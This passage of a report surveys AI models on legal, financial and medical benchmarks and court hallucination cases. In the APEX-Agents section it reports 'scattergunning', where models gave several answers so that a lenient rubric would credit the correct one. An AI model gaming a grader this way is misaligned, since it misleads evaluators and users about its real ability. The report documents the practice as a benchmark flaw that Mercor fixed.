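A report fails whether it misses one minor criterion or the main risk, so even when a model's completion rate is low, some of its failed reports may still be useful. Neither leaderboard includes scores for human lawyers, who would presumably miss some criteria too.

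*PRBench* and the research test mostly cover legal advice. *Ready Jurist One* (2026) scored 17 agents on how well they followed procedure and whether they completed the task in simulated scenarios from Chinese legal practice, at three levels of complexity. Many of the agents had solid legal knowledge but struggled to carry out the steps, and the best scored below 60% overall.

### Products made for legal research

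Legal publishers sell research tools that first search a database of real cases and statutes, then have a model write an answer from the results. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, should make invented cases rarer, but it doesn't eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in such systems. The products have changed since, so these rates shouldn't be taken as current.

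A later comparison was more favourable to AI. In October 2025 Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about American law (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). All four did better than lawyers researching by traditional methods, and their scores were within four points of each other, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Counsel Stack came first. The legal products did better overall than ChatGPT, but the small gap suggests that using a specialist product added little.

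Of the three largest research platforms, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters has since developed its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one evaluation in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, and a law firm choosing between products would learn more from an outside test that included CoCounsel's rivals. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026) notes growing calls for information about how likely and how serious errors in legal AI are.

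### Which legal errors are easy to catch

A hallucination rate is little help in judging risk unless it is broken down by type of error. A model could get the trailer question wrong in at least five ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to catch.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The answer cites a Virginia decision that does not exist | Search for the citation |
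| Real case that does not support the claim | It cites a genuine decision about leases for something the court never held | Read the decision |
| Outdated law | It quotes a section of the code that the legislature has since amended | Check the section's later history |
| Wrong jurisdiction | It applies another state's rule to a Virginia lease | Work out which law governs, then check the rule |
| Missed issue | It never considers whether this is a finance lease | Work through the problem independently |

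The order in the table can vary because lawyers have databases that flag overruled cases, so outdated law is sometimes quicker to spot than a misdescribed decision. At one end of the table, anyone with access to a legal database can detect an invented case in a minute or two, without understanding the dispute. "A cited rule either exists or it doesn’t," David Howorth of the software company Avvoka told the Law Gazette. A missed issue, at the other end, is harder to detect because it leaves no false statement to look up, and every citation in the answer may be real, current and from the right state.

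The evidence suggests that models are weakest on harder legal work. In PRBench, one clear weak point was the "supplemental insight" category, which covers missed exceptions and defences. On the research questions, most models' answers cited more sources than the lawyers' reference answers and were far longer than the lawyers' average of 536 words. Reviewers therefore have a lot to check, and the answer may still omit the deciding point.

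### What reaches the courts

The best-known list of legal AI errors is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It records decisions in which, as Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains, a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Allegations alone do not normally qualify. The count has risen quickly:

| Date | Cases |
|---|---|
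| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The last comes from Vaquill AI, a vendor, which reported that 1,492 of the total were American cases. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day after that. Some of this growth may reflect more AI use or better detection. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count, because the number of filings that used AI without trouble is unknown.

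The list also over-represents errors that are easy to catch. Its entries typically involve fake citations, which an opponent or a judge's clerk can look up. It does include subtler problems, and *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) mentions plagiarised arguments and out-of-date advice. But a brief that overlooked the client's best defence would rarely appear, because no court would have reason to suspect AI.

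Even the most famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), involved more than invented citations. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the dismissal of an injury claim against an airline, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely for standing by the cases after the court questioned them. Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law.

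Three years later the penalties can be much heavier. In a case reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge sanctioned a lawyer for false AI-generated citations by ending the case without a decision on its merits. The judge then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. They had already tried to collect from him directly, and the judge said he had given them the "runaround". In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

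Opposing lawyers are a weaker safeguard if they use AI too. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reported in June that a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both had used AI to argue.

Colleagues can miss the errors too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that, in a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the third, the local counsel. The local counsel had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it.

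A 2026 judgment involving the law firm Pinsent Masons gives a rare view of how such an error gets through, because the judge could read the AI transcript. A junior associate had used an AI tool to prepare a court application. The Law Gazette reports that the tool's output repeatedly included reminders to check its citations against authoritative legal sources. The lawyers responsible for the case didn't know the associate had used AI, although most firms have policies that would normally require disclosure. The reminders were good advice, but they didn't identify the false citation, and the people supervising the application never saw them.

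## How well do models handle financial analysis and advice?

Financial analysis usually stays inside a firm, where a colleague can check it before anyone acts on it, but clients often have no way to check the financial advice they receive. Agents have improved quickly at analysis. In January 2026, no agent passed even a quarter of the tasks in a test of banking, consulting and legal work. By November, the best agents scored above 80% on a revised version. The evidence on advice is thinner and less encouraging. In a September study of personal finance questions, the best model failed two thirds of the hard questions.

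### Tasks from investment banking

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) tested eight models on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, with 160 tasks for each profession. The test comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days acting out each of 33 projects, producing an average of 166 files per project. The models had to find what they needed in those files, without searching the web. Professionals tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task, but the paper doesn't report how many they would have passed.

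In one of the shortest tasks, an agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price implied by a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share in a particular set of accounts. An agent that used the market price instead would return a wrong ratio that looked ordinary.

An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion in the rubric, which has about four on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score in January, at 24.0%. The table, from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, shows the best score in each profession in January and in early September. Newer models have since replaced all of those listed.

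| | January 2026 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 55.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Management consulting | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) | 67.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Corporate law | 25.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 67.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The September column may include partial credit, because Mercor was by then ranking models mainly by the average share of criteria they met. That would exaggerate the improvement, but it wouldn't explain why banking went from the highest score to the lowest. Many banking tasks require a single number that depends on many successive changes to a spreadsheet, so an agent that makes one mistake often scores zero.

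The January agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and 11.0% on all eight. Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time. If Gemini's failures were spread evenly across tasks, the 13.4% would be close to zero, so it must have done some tasks reliably.

### Hedged answers and unread emails

In July 2026 Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The rubric checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so extra wrong answers didn't lower the score. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this practice "scattergunning". It leaves the reader to choose between the answers. They point out that a banker wouldn't normally submit a buyout model with one set of results based on the mean and another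 based on the median.

The revised test has 240 tasks, and a hedged answer to a criterion now scores zero. The new grader wrongly rejects 8.0% of good answers, up from 5.3%. Mercor also added information to the project files to make sure each task has one right answer. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score on a single attempt, 68.6%. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, getting 56.3% of tasks right on all four attempts.

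Agents sometimes failed because they didn't look for the conventions a task required. They had been told that emails and other files might contain these conventions, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's messages in only about 15% of runs. Kimi K3 gained more from searching than any other model did. These mistakes resemble those of the underwriting agents that recommended products their insurer didn't sell.

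Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 84.2%, then Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 80.1%. These scores cover all three professions, and some of the rise since January comes from clearer tasks. Qwen4 Max has the top score, 59.1%, on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation. A firm that quotes an APEX-Agents score should therefore say which version it means.

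### How a valuation goes wrong

Vals AI runs two tests that separate simple financial work from complex work. In one of them, *Finance Agent v2*, agents answer questions about public companies' filings, and an answer that gets an essential fact wrong scores zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash led in June 2026 with 57.86%, though newer models have replaced it. The best scores exceeded 70% on earnings reports and general questions about filings, but fell to between 45 and 50% on questions that involved reconciling figures from several documents. No model exceeded 23% on financial modelling or on working out the prices paid in past takeovers.

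In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, agents build whole spreadsheets that would each take an expert at least five hours. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in October with 76.67%, and each task cost about $16 and took about half an hour. It scored 87% on summaries of a company's data and 70% on both leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer borrows most of the purchase price, and discounted cash flow models, which value a company by the cash it should generate. The spreadsheet test gives much more partial credit than the test behind June's 23%, so the gap between that score and October's 70% doesn't measure progress. It is fairer to compare models within the spreadsheet test, where Gemini 3 Flash, January's leader on APEX-Agents, scored 26% and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 72%.

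When agents built these spreadsheets from scratch, their formulas were correct much more often than their numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks and 64% of the value checks. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number.

Take a company that should generate $100 million in cash next year, growing by 3% a year indefinitely. A simple discounted cash flow model values it as

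$$V = \frac{C}{r - g}$$

where C is next year's cash, g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate, the return that investors and lenders require. Shareholders provide 60% of the company's funding and require 11%. Lenders provide 40% and charge 6%, but interest reduces the company's tax bill, so at a 25% tax rate the debt really costs 4.5%. The discount rate is 0.6 × 11% + 0.4 × 4.5%, or 8.4%, which makes the company worth $1.85 billion. After subtracting $700 million of debt and dividing by 100 million shares, the model gives a share price of $11.52.

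Now suppose the agent finds the 6% interest rate in the accounts and enters it as the after-tax cost of debt. The discount rate becomes 9.0%, the company's value falls to $1.67 billion and the share price falls to $9.67, which is 16% too low. Every formula is correct and $9.67 looks as reasonable as $11.52, so to catch the error a reviewer has to trace the 6% back to its source and notice that nobody adjusted it for tax.

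A valuation can come close to the correct answer and still fail, as one run in Finance Agent v2 shows. Vals AI compared two models, both since superseded, on the same discounted cash flow question. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most of the checks in 12 turns. GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns and produced a similarly structured answer, but its numbers were near the targets without being near enough, and it scored zero on most checks.

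Sometimes the answer key is questionable. On one Finance Agent v2 question, the model's sample answer would probably have served a client better than the official one. The question asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates when they spend less than a minimum share of premiums on care, either 80 or 85% depending on the type of plan. Centene as a whole spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, so the expected answer is that it owed nothing in either year. The sample answer gave both percentages correctly and agreed that the company as a whole was above the minimum. It added that regulators apply the test to individual plans and states, and that a Centene subsidiary had paid $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in 2025. The graders marked it down for not stating that Centene owed nothing.

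### Tax research and tax returns

In tax research, models do best at calculation. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* has 193 test questions, mostly about American corporate tax, and gives agents a calculator and a tool for looking up statutes. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.64%, including partial credit, and met every requirement on 49.22% of the questions. It scored 87.97% on calculations. The best scores were lower on preparing forms and filings (73.18%) and on disputes and deciding which rulings apply (71.08%).

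One public question is about New York and California, which both let a partnership pay state income tax on its partners' behalf and give each partner a credit. Models must explain how the states allocate the credit and whether they refund any excess over the partner's own tax bill. New York refunds the excess, while California only lets the partner carry it forward for up to five years. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, including the two ranked second and third overall. Eleven of the twelve failed a required check on how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one business. The result is harsh because the question doesn't mention such a partner, but a partner with several credits needs that rule and might not know to ask for it.

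Tests of complete tax returns are older. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) covered only the last stage of preparing a return, turning the taxpayer's information into a finished form. It concluded that models still needed conventional tax software, which always produces the same result from the same inputs. A 2026 test by the data company micro1 also required agents to work out which forms to file. GPT-5.4 did best, completing 28% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. All three models tested failed the same 44% of the criteria. Newer models have since replaced them, so these results may not reflect what current models can do.

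### Advice to clients

The largest recent study of financial advice comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax to 18 models, five times each. The answers were wrong or incomplete 57% of the time, excluding one retired model.

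An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The models failed 88% of the time on questions Saturn defined as hard, which were scenarios with several parts, in which tax rules interact and the answer needs precise figures. They failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. Some models failed 99% of the harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

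The choice of models affected the headline figure. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so the headline figure implies that about ten of the 17 were free. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, did worst among the free models, failing 82% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, did best among them, failing 56% of the time. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, did best overall, with 61% of its answers right, but it still failed 67% of the hard questions. Newer versions have replaced all three.

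Saturn has a commercial interest in these results. *The State of AI in Advice* describes Saturn's business as built on supporting human advisers, who compete with chatbots for clients' questions. Saturn also chose the study's questions and decided what a complete answer had to include, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the study.

Most of the errors Randall describes were omissions. Missing figures, limits and deadlines made up 18.4%, and other incomplete answers made up 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated guidance for 2.3%. The wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as the right ones.

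Leaving out one fact can be expensive. In the 2025–26 tax year, most people in the UK could pay up to £60,000 into pensions before facing an extra tax charge. For someone who had already drawn taxable income flexibly from a pension, the limit on further payments into most personal pensions was £10,000. Suppose a woman in that position asks a chatbot for the limit, is told £60,000 and pays in £40,000. She is £30,000 over her limit and, at a 40% tax rate, owes £12,000. Checking the chatbot's figure on a government website might not reveal the error, because £60,000 is the standard allowance.

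According to Professional Adviser, such errors could cost "tens of thousands of pounds". Saturn graded answers but did not measure what anyone lost by following them.

Agents that serve a firm's customers must also follow the firm's own policies. In τ³-Banking, a test listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, agents handle tasks such as disputed payments using more than 700 linked policy documents. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score, 59.8%, and the next four models are within about four points of it. Their order means little because the test has only 97 tasks. None of the five is close to reliable.

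### What makes a financial question hard

In Saturn's study, models got 54% of the easiest questions right but only 12% of the hard ones. Small errors may have accumulated, as they did across the rules of an insurance claim, rather than ability dropping sharply on hard questions. If hard questions had about 3.4 times as many required items as easy ones, and models were equally reliable on every item, the pass rate would still fall from 54% to about 12% (0.54^3.4). Breaking a question into parts and checking each one would help if small errors were accumulating, but would help much less if the model didn't know how the tax rules interact.

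Saturn's hard questions and the analysis-test categories where models did worst both require a model to choose the right rule and carry precise numbers through several steps. Arithmetic alone is less of a problem, at least for agents with a calculator. The agents in Tax Agent Bench had tools that a client using a chatbot may not get, so scores from professional tests are a poor guide to the advice the public receives.

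Current models are most useful when they have the sources they need and one mistake doesn't affect the rest of the work. They can find figures in filings, summarise a company's data and build a well-organised first draft of a spreadsheet, sometimes very cheaply. GPT-6 Luna scored 68.52% on the Excel Modeling Benchmark at 14 cents per task. Models also do fairly well on self-contained tax questions. The top score on Vals AI's *TaxEval* was 80.38% in September 2026, by which time Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because scores had levelled off. In accounting, Gemini 4 Argon leads Mercor's 100-task test with 71.5%, so an accountant would still have to find and correct more than a quarter of the work.

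## How well do models handle specialist medical questions?

AI models now get almost every question right on medical licensing exams, but their advice on real specialist cases often leaves out steps the patient needs. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to score 100% on MedQA, a widely used set of licensing-exam questions, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). A few months earlier, researchers had tested 24 AI systems on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Many of the systems outscored generalist doctors on the same cases, so relying on a generalist instead is not safer.

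### From exam questions to open cases

Models' medical exam scores were already near the maximum in 2025. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from that year scored between 95.6 and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 98.4% of the easy questions right and 93.2% of the difficult ones, so its error rate was about four times as high on the difficult questions. Models have also improved quickly on specialist exams. In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.6% on 702 orthopaedic questions, compared with 69.7% for the older GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all of the models mentioned here.

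Exam scores overstate models' medical ability, partly because exams list the right answer among the options. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,113 difficult cases from ten leading medical journals, and they had to name the disease without any options. The best model, o3, got 51.12% of the cases right, and its predecessor o1 got 31.09%. When the cases became multiple-choice questions with four options, o1 scored 61.90%. Guessing explains only part of the rise, because a model that knew 31.09% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 48%. The wrong options were also hard to dismiss, since most were close but incorrect diagnoses from o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

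Zhu and colleagues removed every case that any of three other models could solve in two attempts, so the low scores on the open version don't mean that o3 would misdiagnose half of all patients, or even half of all difficult ones. The filter also lowered those three models' scores. One of them, Baichuan-M1, scored below 10% without options and 58.31% with them.

Models show a smaller version of the same effect on French exam questions. According to *MediQAl*, they scored about 5 points lower on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions that tested understanding. The gap was 7.5 points when models wrote their own answers and about 4 points when they chose from a list.

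Another way to separate reasoning from recognition is to alter the exam questions. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the correct answers to MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in the 68 questions used. A model that has learned to associate symptoms with a familiar phrase can no longer find that phrase among the options. A lower score on the altered questions would still be ambiguous, because a model could reason well but avoid an option that is seldom correct on exams.

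### Questions that doctors send to specialists

The strongest evidence on specialist work comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated how much each action would help or harm the patient.

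The ratings separate errors of commission, which are recommendations the patient would be better off without, from errors of omission, which are failures to recommend something the patient needs.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted her next dose in two weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. This was an error of commission, because the usual guidance after such a severe reaction is to stop the drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. If it had left out contacting the oncologist, the rest of its advice would still have been correct, but the oncologist might not have known that the drug had been stopped.

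The overall score combines precision, P, the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, R, the share of the needed actions that it recommends:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Actions count for more if getting them wrong could do more harm, with weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a patient with a bladder infection needs a urine test (weight 1), advice on when to come back (8) and an antibiotic (24). A plan that leaves out only the advice has a recall of 25/33, or 76%, and an overall score of 86%. A plan that leaves out only the antibiotic has a recall of 27% and an overall score of 43%. Both plans have 100% precision because neither recommends anything wrong.

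Wu and colleagues tested 20 general and medical models and four clinical search tools, which look up medical sources before they answer. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system reduced that share by only a third, while the best reduced it by more than 90%.

The clinical search tools did best as a group. General models did better when asked for a complete plan, but the search tools did worse, probably because their makers had already given them detailed instructions.

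The differences among the four tools were not statistically significant, so the dispute between two of the companies over which tool won matters little to a hospital choosing one. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that Doximity's tool came first and that OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to a competitor being able to ask for a retest.

These error rates measure potential harm, not harm to actual patients, and the grading was strict. A second model compared each answer with the doctors' list and often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add out of habit. However, an error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated the action that way, and the grading model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

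The researchers also wrote ten versions of each case, adding details that should not have changed the advice, such as an old illness. Every system did worse on these. Some of that decline is probably ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers tracked each system's worst score as they added versions, which can only fall or stay the same. The clinical search tools declined less than the general models.

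In a script concordance test, the test-taker is given a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then judges how far the finding should change a doctor's judgment. Wu and colleagues cite a study using these tests as evidence that better scores on knowledge tests have not consistently led to better handling of complex cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar trouble when the facts of an insurance claim changed.

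### Why omissions are harder to notice

A doctor can't look up a test or treatment that an answer leaves out. As with a missed legal issue, the doctor can find the omission only by working out what a complete answer would contain. This is often harder in medicine, because primary care doctors usually write to a specialist when a case is outside their own expertise.

An incomplete answer also looks like a complete one. The cardiologist Eric Topol told Lazarus that today's models maintain an "illusion of readiness" and that omissions need to be as close to zero as possible. Topol co-chairs a programme in which doctors check answers from Doximity's tool, so he has a professional stake in human review, but the Stanford results support his concern.

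Models can leave out expressions of uncertainty as well as treatments. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents in which annotators had marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty. When the models summarised or revised the text, they often kept fewer than half of these expressions unchanged. If "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", a doctor may treat the patient without ordering the test that would have confirmed or ruled it out. A reviewer who searched the original record for "pneumonia" could miss the error because the word appears there too.

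A second model can catch some omissions. In the Stanford cases, systems improved when a strong model did the final review. A model from a different company reviewed the work better than the original model did, but only by 2.6 points. A weak final reviewer could make the advice worse.

### How models compare with doctors

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 (since superseded) and two with any tools they liked. The doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still below leading models working alone.

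In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 suggested many appropriate steps that the doctors then left out of their plans, which helps explain the result. If the doctors had added all of its suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's own, so each evidently included things the other missed. Some doctors may also have left out steps they took for granted, which the grading would have counted as errors even though a patient might have received the right care. No specialists took part, so the trial doesn't show whether models can match the people these questions were meant for.

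Doctors also scored below models on HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. The doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the test deliberately includes a large share of the hardest conversations. The Decoder gives these scores from April 2026:

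| | Score | Points above doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 0.1 |
| Doctors | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 differ by less than 2 points, while running GPT-5.4 in software made for clinicians added almost 11. Some of that gain may come from how OpenAI designed the test. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. Newer models have since replaced Sol and every model in the table.

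The original HealthBench shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions and criteria. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, scored 95.7% on criteria that at least two doctors had validated, 67.2% on the full test and 46.2% on its hardest conversations. A vendor could quote whichever of these HealthBench results suited it.

Models have their largest lead over doctors in diagnosing published cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses several AI agents that debate a case. It starts with a short summary and has to request each further finding, as a doctor would. *Microsoft’s MAI‑DxO outperforms doctors on complex case sets* (Shroff, 2025) reports that it solved 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved 20%. It also ordered 28% fewer tests in the simulation. However, the doctors worked from memory, and in practice they would look things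 up and consult colleagues. A newer Microsoft tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). But in another test by Microsoft's researchers, the strongest model got only about 40% of its questions right, according to *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (Sina, 2026).

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that written cases give models an unfair advantage. A clinician has already seen the patient and decided what to write down, so the model skips a large part of the doctor's job. The paper goes too far in calling comparisons of models and doctors on written cases scientifically invalid, since doctors send each other written questions like those in the Stanford cases. But its objection does apply to claims about diagnosing patients in person.

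*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* tested models on structured clinical data and chest X-rays from 120 patients. The physicians' primary diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 90.8% of patients, compared with 65.0% for ChatGPT-5.2, 63.3% for Microsoft Copilot and 48.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study covers one clinic, and newer versions have replaced ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

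Models can also match doctors on average and still make worse mistakes. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* compared how eight clinicians and eleven models sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Five of the models agreed with the reference answers at least as well as the clinicians did as a group. But several models confused the highest level with the lowest, which none of the clinicians did, even though some of them did poorly.

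### Models at work in clinics

Models do well on more routine clinical work. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, on 325 simulated tasks from the inbox of a medical records system. In one, the model had to read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then draft ibuprofen dosing instructions for the parents. Physicians rated 99% of the work clinically safe. A clinician had final approval in these tasks, and a model can score highly on the safety of the actions it took while still omitting things it should have done.

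Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used a model to comment on clinicians' decisions. Its earlier software relied on fixed decision trees and struggled with the variety of cases. The first version of its replacement, AI Consult, gave feedback on a visit when the clinician asked. Penda then audited 100 randomly selected cases and found some improvements in care, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). An internal audit of that size can't establish how many errors the model prevented. But because the clinician has already made a plan, a patient is usually no worse off when the model overlooks something than they would be without it.

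### Where the errors fall

Most of these results concern clinicians' work, and the evidence on the public's use of chatbots is harder to apply to current models. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which four older models gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. Free chatbots have improved since then. In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default free model, performed about as well as its leading models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

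The evidence doesn't settle whether models' errors concentrate in rare diseases, in particular specialties or in cases with missing information, though knowing this would help with specialist work.

The evidence that models miss rare diseases comes largely from one example in DiagnosisArena. A man in his sixties had palpitations, and scans showed a thin strand of tissue moving in the channel through which blood leaves the heart. He had been born with extra tissue on a heart valve. Of the eight models whose answers Zhu and colleagues reproduce, only o3-mini ranked this diagnosis first. Most of the others suggested a benign tumour or small growths on the valve. The researchers conclude that models favour common diseases over the evidence in the case. That is plausible, but the test contains few ordinary cases for comparison, because the researchers chose difficult ones and removed those that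 were easy to solve.

Differences between specialties are just as uncertain, because the Stanford test has only ten original cases in each, too few for a reliable ranking. Errors of omission do seem to vary by subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions between 0 and 4. GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded, scored 0 on several emergency questions but 4 on one question about reducing harm, where five other models scored 1 or 2.

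The largest gap in the evidence is whether models notice missing information. Wu and colleagues added details to some cases so that readers could interpret them, and Zhu and colleagues removed cases in which doctors noticed that something was missing. Both decisions make the tests fairer, but real referrals often lack a test result or a full list of medicines, and these tests can't measure how often a model would notice.

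In the Stanford results, errors clustered in particular cases. When a system did badly on one version of a case, it tended to do badly on the others. The intraclass correlation was 0.5 to 0.85, where 0 means that results on different versions of a case are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. A hospital that finds a case its system handles badly should therefore expect it to handle similar patients badly too, even if their records differ in details that don't affect the treatment.

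## Is the decline on expert work abrupt or gradual?

On average, AI models' success rates fall gradually as professional tasks get longer. In the largest study of this decline, workers rated AI output on 6,648 job tasks, and success fell by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. Two tests of expert work, Agents' Last Exam and XpertBench, can't establish a sudden fall because of how their makers chose the tasks, although their results seem to show one. The average can also hide sudden falls on particular kinds of work, so a firm can't assume that its own cases follow the gradual trend.

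### The case for an abrupt fall

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam from projects that professionals had completed at work. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields. An agent gets a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and in most tasks a program compares the agent's files with the expert's. The tasks range from extracting the figures in a company's annual report to simulating how plastic fills a mould.

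The team released about a tenth of the tasks publicly and sorted them into three slightly overlapping tiers. The table shows the results for OpenAI's Codex software running GPT-5.5, the system with the best overall pass rate in June 2026. GPT-5.5 has since been superseded.

| Tier | Tasks | Passed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
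| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

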